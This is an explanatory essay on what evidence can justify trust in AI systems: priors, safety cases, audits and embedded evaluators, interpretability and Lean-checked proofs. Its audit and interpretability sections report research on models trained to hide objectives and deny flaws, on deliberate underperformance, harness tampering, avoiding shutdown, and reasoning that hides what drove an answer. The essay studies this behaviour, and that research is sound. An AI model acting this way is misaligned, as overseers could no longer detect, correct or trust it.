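The firm can't get the prior from the 200 memos, because it needs the prior before reading them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The assessor is confident partly because the system's developers had to meet Level 3 of IEC 61508, an international safety standard. But this is a good reason only if about nine in ten systems built to that level are that reliable. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished to find that users of the standard still didn't agree on what compliance shows about a system's reliability.

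Their 1993 paper shows how a record of earlier systems could justify the figure. If an observer starts with no opinion about how often a development process succeeds, and all n systems built with it so far have succeeded, the chance that the next will succeed is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Two successes out of two give 75%, and eight out of eight give 90%. It takes 98 to reach 99%.

Somebody must also have established that the eight earlier systems were good. If every system fails either once in 100 memos or once in 100,000, lawyers would have to redo about 460 memos from each system, and pass only systems with no faults, to cut a bad system's chance of passing to 1%. This isn't enough if other failure rates are possible, since a system that fails once in 1,000 memos would pass the same test 63% of the time. By the 3/n bound, lawyers would need about 300,000 faultless memos from each system to rule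 out failure rates above one in 100,000.

The new system must also resemble the other eight. The training record is needed to show that the developer used the same kind of data, the same objective and the same lawyers to mark the answers. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* includes a similar criterion for aircraft software, that the developer has already used the same processes for software of at least the same level in a certified product. But Littlewood and Strigini knew of no measure of how similar two software projects are, and in the speech experiment even models trained with identical recipes behaved very differently on unfamiliar recordings. For AI systems, (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) is therefore probably optimistic.

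### Procedures in place of error rates

New York's legal institutions also rely on procedures, but they have no comparable record of results. Williams found repeated requests in their documents for evidence that doesn't exist. A training course teaches lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate", and a guide tells legal aid organisations to track their own error rates. Most of these requests come from bar associations and educators rather than court rules. The state bar association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

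Institutions use compulsory training, checklists, written policies and human review. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. The court ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI.

Unlike DO-178B, which governs how developers build a system, training courses and checklists govern what lawyers do with its output, so they help only if lawyers can recognise the errors. Lawyers who follow a checklist and look up every citation can catch some of what Williams calls errors of commission, but not errors of omission.

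Some errors of commission are hard to catch too. In a 2026 experiment that Williams cites, researchers planted errors in the citations of legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The most sensitive system found 83% of the errors, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably noticed cases that didn't exist, but not cases that the brief misdescribed.

Williams concludes that process can't substitute for missing evidence. That is true of the New York measures, because nobody has measured how many errors they prevent. But a firm could test a review procedure and use the results as evidence. Suppose it secretly gave partners 50 memos with known faults, all on invented clients, and the partners caught 30. If those faults were typical, review would cut a 6% fault rate to about 2.4%.

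### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Rushby divides it into claims about safety, evidence about the system, and an argument that connects them. A standard such as DO-178B specifies the evidence but leaves the argument unstated, so people may not notice when the evidence doesn't suit an unusual system. A safety case makes the argument explicit and lets developers choose their own methods, but this freedom can lead to bad arguments. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

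*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developers would train the agent through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in one another's answers to help a judge. The argument makes four claims:

- The agent has become good at debate.
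- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Developers can support the claim about debating skill with records from training. The claim that skill at debate leads to honesty is harder to support, and it has the same role as the assumption that following DO-178B leads to fewer failures. Experiments on questions with known answers could provide some evidence, but the developers would also need a reason to think that the agent is just as honest when nobody can check its answers.

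In a safety case for the memo system, the developer could claim that the system will make at most two errors in 10,000 memos. The evidence would be the eight earlier systems and the 200 clean memos, and the argument would be the calculation above. A partner who doubted the claim would then know what to ask, such as whether the developer had, since the eighth system, replaced the lawyers who marked the training answers.

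## Evidence from audits

An AI audit is an examination of a system, or of the company behind it, by people who did not build the system. An auditor can sometimes check things that a law firm can't, such as who marked the training answers. The developer may decline to tell the firm, or may give a wrong answer in good faith. Someone who never sees the auditor's evidence can still treat the result as a reason for trust, as long as the auditor would have found a serious fault if there were one and would have been free to report it.

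### What auditors examine

Auditors can read a developer's documents, test the system's behaviour, inspect its internal workings or study the organisation that runs it. Each task needs a different kind of access.

| Object of the audit | A question about the memo system | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Did lawyers mark the training answers, as the developer claims? | Training records, test results, internal reports |
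| Behaviour | Does the system leave out decisions that hurt the client's case? | The model, preferably with and without its safeguards, and any reasoning it writes before answering |
| Internals | Did the system register a decision that it then left out? | The model's weights (the numbers set by training) and interpretability tools for reading its internal activity |
| Organisation | What happens after a client reports a faulty memo? | Staff interviews, incident records, internal systems |

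Many audits are only partial. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside groups that tested early versions of GPT-5. Several of them could read the model's written reasoning and look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. For another model, gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders only to review its method of estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, because few organisations had the equipment to repeat the experiments. OpenAI changed the method in response to their criticism, but the reviewers had to trust the company to run the experiments properly.

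Auditors who see only the finished model can miss problems that arose earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, well before the stage at which outsiders usually test. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit evaluator METR therefore assessed the risks from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

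### From the auditor to the user

An audit gives a user warranted trust only if a serious fault in the system would have changed what the user believes. For that to happen, the auditor must find the fault and report it clearly, and the user must learn of the finding and apply it to the right system. Suppose auditors find 70% of serious faults and clearly report 80% of those, and half of law firms hear about a published fault before they rely on the system. A serious fault then has only a 28% chance of lowering a given firm's trust (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5).

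An auditor with full access may still be unable to publish its evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list important evidence that it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they can't judge for themselves whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

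The user can also apply a sound finding to the wrong contract. Auditors of leading AI companies mostly examine whether models deceive people, evade control or could help to cause a catastrophe. A partner who reads that independent experts found little risk in a model may trust its legal research more, although the auditors didn't check any points of law. Like Grace, who trusted a system because of last year's certificate, the partner may also be using a version that the auditors never saw.

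### Testing the auditors

An auditor's clean report is little evidence that a system is sound if the auditor would have passed a faulty one too. The most direct way to check whether auditors can catch flaws is a known-answer test, in which researchers train a flaw into a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring that developers use to reward good answers, then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same flaw. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues contrast the teams' success with a later game in which auditors who could only converse with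 the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose.

Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the model's flaw, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They built 56 models by planting each of 14 flaws, such as flattering users or inventing citations, in four ways. They also trained the models not to admit their flaws. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the flaw. An investigation succeeded if any guess described the planted flaw.

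The auditing agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools for inspecting the models' internals helped with some kinds of model but did worse overall than the best conversational tools. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do considerably better.

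The agent often failed even when it had the evidence. In some investigations, it received summaries that plainly described the planted flaw, but misclassified the flaw as ordinary flattery and stopped pursuing it. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they didn't have. The agent then followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

### Counting false alarms

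AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses, and every model in it has a planted flaw. Its success rates therefore can't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model. If an auditor reported ten suspected flaws and at most one was real, the developer would have a lot of checking to do.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) does measure false alarms, in a related task. Its AI auditors read changes to the software that surrounds an AI agent and look for edits that tamper with it. Special training raised the share of planted tampering that one auditor located from 48.2% to 83.4%. But the trained auditor also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits that the researchers had planted. If one edit in ten is tampering, and the planted edits are typical, the chance that a flagged edit is tampering is

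(0.1 × 0.834) ÷ (0.1 × 0.834 + 0.9 × 0.812) ≈ 10.2%

The auditor's warning would barely change the 10% that everyone started with, despite the impressive detection rate.

Suspicion can lead a chatbot to catch more errors but also to doubt sound work. In a small demonstration reported in *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave ChatGPT one sound set of results from a student chemistry experiment and five versions with a planted error. Asked for a routine evaluation, ChatGPT caught three of the five errors. In one that it missed, a volume was given in litres instead of millilitres, and ChatGPT calculated a believable yield from a thousand times too much liquid. When told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, it caught all five errors but also raised speculative doubts about the sound results. Lavinda ran each case only once, so the counts illustrate a method and don't estimate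 how often ChatGPT makes these mistakes.

Auditors in a planted-flaw test know there is something to find, as ChatGPT did after the hint. Sheshadri and colleagues told their agent to identify the planted behaviour. Someone auditing a real system doesn't know whether it has a serious flaw and may stop looking sooner. A better test would mix sound and flawed models and leave the auditors to work out which are which.

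### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Detection rates from planted flaws are useful only if auditors would do about as well on flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to expect auditors to do worse on those. Researchers plant a flaw through short, narrow extra training, which changes a small part of the model and can leave readable traces. A flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more widely spread and harder to see.

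Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The models in AuditBench were trained to hide their flaws, which is not true of many models with natural faults. If a memo system overlooks Ohio decisions because it was never given any, an auditor who knows Ohio law could find the gap in an afternoon.

An auditor's success depends heavily on how researchers plant the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some flaws by training models on documents that described the behaviour, and others by training them on conversations that demonstrated it. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. On models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training against confession, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows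 which kind of planted flaw is closer to the flaws of future systems, so an auditor's record on one kind is weak evidence about the others.

Testers also have to confirm that the flaw is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied two conditions, fixed in advance, to 13 AuditBench models. Each model had to show its flaw in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that there is little to find. The auditing method under study worked on all seven that passed, but these were the models with the most obvious flaws. Seven successes out of seven are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%.

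Audits could also be tested on natural faults that came to light later. Auditors could examine an old version of a system without being told which faults its users have since discovered. The memo system's developer, for example, could supply a version that it withdrew after complaints. Such faults are realistic, but the test would leave out any that nobody has noticed yet, and audits are most needed for those.

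An audit can miss a real flaw. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 scenarios that gave AI models a task and an opportunity to weaken some control over themselves, which the task did not require. In one, several models got a perfect score only because they never noticed that a shutdown would interrupt their work, and so had no reason to avoid it. A more observant model with the same inclinations might have failed. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes from earlier work with OpenAI.

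### What a clean report implies

Suppose that 10% of AI systems have a serious flaw, and that an audit finds the flaw in 70% of them. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that a system with a clean report is nevertheless flawed is

Pr(flawed | clean report) = (0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%

The audit cut the risk by about two-thirds. The size of the cut depends on the detection rate. The table includes two detection rates from AuditBench, 22% and 58%, but real audits may do better or worse.

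| Share of serious flaws that the audit finds | Share of systems with clean reports that are still flawed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 70% | 3.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

Someone who knew only that three of four teams had succeeded could put the remaining risk anywhere between about 0.1% and 8.3%. Testers would need about 320 attempts on separately flawed systems to measure a detection rate of 70% to within five percentage points.

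False alarms change both results. If the audit also reports a serious flaw in 20% of sound systems, fewer sound systems receive clean reports, and 4.0% of the systems with clean reports are flawed. Only 28% of the systems that fail the audit are flawed, so a firm that rejected all of them would mostly be rejecting sound systems.

A second audit whose misses are independent of the first's lowers the share of flawed systems among those that pass from 3.2% to about 1%. If it uses the same methods and misses the same flaws, the share stays at 3.2%. A firm should therefore prefer a second auditor who works differently from the first, even if that auditor's detection rate is somewhat lower.

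The assumption that 10% of systems are flawed matters as much as the detection rate. If 40% were flawed, about 17% of systems with clean reports would be flawed. As with the prior for a development process, someone has to estimate this starting percentage from systems whose quality is already known.

### Who audits the leading laboratories

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions.

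OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own subject. For example, METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run so far, and Goodfire is to study models' internals. The terms of three of these arrangements compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
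|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its own conclusions and may disclose whether redactions affected them | Two reports, which may explain how redactions affected the conclusions | Its own report, which may not include results on internal-only models |

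OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI must approve any requests for more access, as well as the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

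The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because, as Apollo Research argues, some of the most serious risks may arise before a company releases a model. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will not see them. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research is allowed to say so.

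These terms are still less restrictive than OpenAI's earlier ones. In 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications, and the contract excerpts it released required written approval. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company now wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay protects users if attackers could exploit the problem, but if the system's answers are at fault, users go on trusting them until the assessors publish.

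### How independent are the auditors?

METR takes no payment for its work at Anthropic, nor does Transluce for its work at OpenAI, although both receive free use of the companies' models or computers. But auditors can lose independence in other ways. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

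METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR is independent, but it doesn't establish that METR would publish a finding that could block a product's sale. Gyges is right that an evaluator who depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid losing it.

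Auditors' independence is also of limited use if they don't know what to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that outsiders can dispute how to interpret it and develop better methods. On this view, heavy redaction hinders the development of auditing methods as well as readers' understanding of a particular report.

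Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' controls, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Precise claims answer half of Cotra's objection, but evaluators still need methods that would expose a false claim. The claim about monitors is the easiest to test this way. Researchers could give some models a tendency to subvert controls, leave others without it, and count how often the monitors correctly flag the first group and wrongly flag the second.

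## Evidence from understood mechanisms and proofs

Auditors could test a developer's claims about an AI system more directly if they knew how the system produced its answers. That knowledge might also support trust in untested cases. Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what the activity inside a neural network represents and how it leads to an output. For some questions in mathematics, a computer can instead check an AI's proof of its answer, even when nobody understands the proof.

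### What a mechanism adds to a score

Suppose two programs add whole numbers. One looks up the answer in a table of all one million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. The other adds column by column and carries, as children learn to do. Both give the correct answer for every pair in the table, so testing them on those pairs can't distinguish them. But someone who has examined how they work knows that only the second can add numbers above 999, including 20-digit ones.

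A law firm could use the same kind of knowledge about its memo system. If the system chooses between conflicting decisions by the rank of the court, a partner can expect it to follow an old supreme court ruling over a new trial court ruling, even in a branch of law that the firm's sample of 200 memos didn't cover. If it chooses the most recent decision, the partner can expect it to follow the trial court ruling.

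Applying what was learned from old cases to a new one assumes that the system handles them the same way. A neural network may have several ways of reaching an answer, and unfamiliar questions may trigger a different one. Researchers can sometimes check this, even without knowing the right answer, by seeing whether the same internal parts are active in the new case. An accuracy score doesn't show whether the system is handling a particular new case the same way.

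### Propose, predict, intervene, compare

Researchers usually test a proposed mechanism for how a network reaches an answer by changing one part of that mechanism. They predict what the change will do, make it, and compare the result with the prediction.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, followed these steps with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. They gave it 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, it answered only 48.1% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

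The proposed mechanism involves *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers have matched to concepts, and *attention*, the operation by which a model draws information from earlier parts of a text. Goel and colleagues found that features for detecting harm and for refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. When they suppressed a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

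| Step | In the experiment | What the researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Harm and refusal features reduce attention to the correct answer | Facts about the model |
| Predict | Suppressing the refusal feature will bring back the original answers | Facts about the model |
| Intervene | Suppress it and ask the questions again | Facts about the model |
| Compare | Accuracy rises from 48.1% to 93% | An answer key, or the model's original answers |

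Goel and colleagues scored the model's answers against a key. But the model had originally answered every question correctly, so comparing its new answers with its original ones would have given the same percentages. Researchers could therefore run this kind of experiment on questions whose correct answers nobody knows. They would learn what made the model change its answers, but not whether the original answers were correct.

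People need ground truth about the world to know whether a mechanism leads to right answers. An experiment could show that the memo system ranks courts correctly internally, but only legal knowledge can show that ranking courts is a good way to settle conflicts. The partner already has that knowledge and doesn't need scored memos to get it. To this extent, a mechanism is an exception to the premise that people can learn which indicators to believe only from checked outputs.

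The exception is narrow because a mechanism rarely accounts for everything. Even in this simple setting, about nine of the 129 answers stayed wrong after the intervention. An intervention is also weak evidence if changing unrelated features by the same amount has the same effect.

Tools for reading a network's activity also need known-answer tests, which use problems whose intermediate steps researchers already know. For example, a model asked for the highest court of the state that contains Toledo should represent "Ohio" at some point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its work. In their evaluations, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier tools did.

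### Explanations that look right

Many explanations of AI outputs come from simpler methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the result. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, examined how the inventors of such methods justified them. One popular method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides a model's output into a sum of contributions:

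f(x) ≈ R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

where R₁ is the contribution of the first part of the input, and so on. Most of the experiments in the original paper were meant to demonstrate the visual quality of the resulting explanations. People can judge whether a highlighted image looks sensible, but a sensible-looking explanation may not describe what the model did.

Many different explanations can also satisfy the formula. Suppose a credit model adds 10 points to an applicant's risk score only if the applicant is young *and* has recently moved. One explanation could assign 5 points to each fact, and another could assign all 10 to the move. Both add up to 10, but neither shows that removing either fact would lower the score by 10 points. Testing the model with each fact removed would reveal this, but asking people which explanation they prefer would not.

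Mattioli and colleagues add that an explanation people can understand has to leave things out. A complete one would include all the model's weights and training data, which nobody could follow. These omissions allow what critics call "fairwashing", in which an explanation makes a discriminatory model look fair. Users may not notice, as in the 2020 experiment with mislabelled charts.

### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove the answer

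Language models can also produce explanations in words. Many write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and this text looks like a record of how they reached the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what led to its answer. They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning gave other grounds for an answer the model had apparently taken from the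 hint.

For this experiment, the researchers needed only the hint, the model's two answers and its written reasoning, not the correct answers. People can therefore measure faithfulness on questions they can't answer themselves.

Both models date from early 2025, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. A model may need written steps to complete a long calculation, so its reasoning may be more informative there. But newer models need those steps less. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

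### Faithful reasoning and sound reasoning

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the output, and *sound* if the reasoning it describes supports the conclusion. A memo's explanation can have either quality without the other.

| | The reasoning is sound | The reasoning is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The memo relies on a supreme court ruling, and so did the system | The memo treats newer decisions as always outranking older ones, and so did the system |
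| **Unfaithful** | The memo relies on a supreme court ruling, but the system followed a hint about what the partner wanted | The memo treats newer decisions as always outranking older ones, but the system followed the hint |

Lawyers can test a memo's soundness by reading the law, without the experiments on the model that researchers use to test faithfulness. An unfaithful memo can still be useful if the partner reads the supreme court ruling and finds that it settles the question. But the partner learns little from this check about the next memo, in which the hint may point to the wrong answer.

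A faithful explanation of bad reasoning is still useful, because the partner then knows to distrust the system wherever old and new decisions conflict. Intrinsic trust needs a faithful explanation, sound reasoning, and a user who can recognise sound reasoning.

### What interpretability can support so far

Inferring how a system will behave in untested cases from its mechanism works best when someone understands the whole mechanism, as with the program that adds in columns. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand language models this fully, by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now prioritizes work likely to help safety within about 18 months. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar move at Google DeepMind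 away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Even partial understanding has become useful. Lindsey's team investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. In these cases, it matters what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs on models in use, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

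Looking inside a model can also show that a test score is misleading. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that developers had trained to forget dangerous facts about cybersecurity. Such models score badly on questions about those facts, but most of the methods in the study appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

They also used individual neurons, chosen without any labelled examples, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so labels are still valuable when they are available.

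The law firm could use current methods to get a warning that a memo system was following a hint, or to help explain a bad memo afterwards. These methods can't yet show that the system's way of doing legal research will work on questions outside the sample.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematicians can be sure of some AI answers without understanding the AI. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that people leave the checking to software. The most popular such software among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

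In Lean, a theorem works like a specification, and a proof is an object that has to meet it. Suppose Lean's library contains the theorem that the square of every even number is even. A proof that applies this theorem to 6 must supply the number 6 and a proof that 6 is even. A small program called the *kernel* compares each piece with what the theorem requires, and rejects the proof if any piece is missing or of the wrong kind. It checks the proof that 6 is even in the same way, and so on until only definitions and axioms remain. The kernel follows fixed rules and needs no mathematical insight, so the result of the check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

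In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to find even slightly better approximate solutions than a standard method does. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that the proof had a Lean certificate before any human seemed to have understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help.

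This is the strongest form of warranted trust. Nobody knew in advance whether the conjecture was true, and many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted it. But people's confidence depends on the quality of the proof, because a working kernel would have rejected a proof with even one invalid step.

A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed in 2009. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with vastly fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. When Aaronson (2026) wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, he had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it.

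The two reasons guard against different mistakes. The kernel is much better than people at finding an invalid step. In 2019 Aaronson wrote about an attempted solution of the same conjecture, and the attempt later turned out to be fallacious. Human experts are better placed to notice that a valid proof establishes something other than the conjecture.

People can also misread a theorem that is correct and correctly stated. After the announcement, a computer science professor told 137,000 followers on X that the proof ended the dream of quantum supremacy. According to Aaronson, it rules out only one type of quantum advantage, which hardly anyone expected to exist.

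### Trusting the checker

A certificate is only as reliable as the kernel that issued it. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel and Nanoda, a separate checker by another programmer, both accepted the disproof.

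The disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of a definition, and the disproof used that part to hold an expression that a week-old version of Nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug when the disproof appeared, and Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel within days.

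Two proof checkers give much better protection than one if their failures are independent. But their failures are not independent when someone searches for a proof that fools both. AI models are good at such searches, although Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile, and knows of no case in which one caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura reports some evidence on the other side: after the Collatz episode, researchers used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and Nanoda caught every one they found. Since these mistakes came from a deliberate search, Paulson could still be right that no checker had ever caught such an error in a real proof.

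Lean's developers responded by proving a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this checker, con-leche, which Claude models wrote under Breitner's close supervision. It comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into a second programming language because the same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

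Lean's original kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A faulty con-leche would probably have failed this check, because it could have passed only if the original kernel had a bug that happened to hide the fault. By contrast, if Roxanne judged her petrol gauge by its own readings, it would pass whether or not it worked. When Anthropic's Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. They could hardly have read the proof themselves, since it is 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*) and would take about 200 days to read at one line per second without a break.

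### Trusting the axioms

Even a perfect checker has to assume some axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can establish its own consistency, so proofs can't remove this assumption. For Lean, Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate standard set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some added axioms about very large infinite sets. Anyone who already accepts modern mathematics therefore takes little extra risk in trusting Lean's axioms.

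A proof's author can also add an axiom or mark a step as missing with the keyword "sorry". Lean can list both, so they do no harm if someone checks the list.

### Trusting the statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A careless version in Lean states that for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3,

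aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Mistakes that produce a different true statement are more dangerous than mistakes that produce a false one, which would come to light because nobody could prove it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, meaning that at some point x its value is at least as large as at every other point y. If an author forgets to require that the set be nonempty, the statement is false for the empty set and has no proof. If the author instead swaps the order of "some x" and "every y", the result is only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large. The kernel would accept a one-line proof of this, because x can be y itself.

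In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. One of these proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. According to Xena, the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture. Xena counts around 38 papers whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code stated each paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

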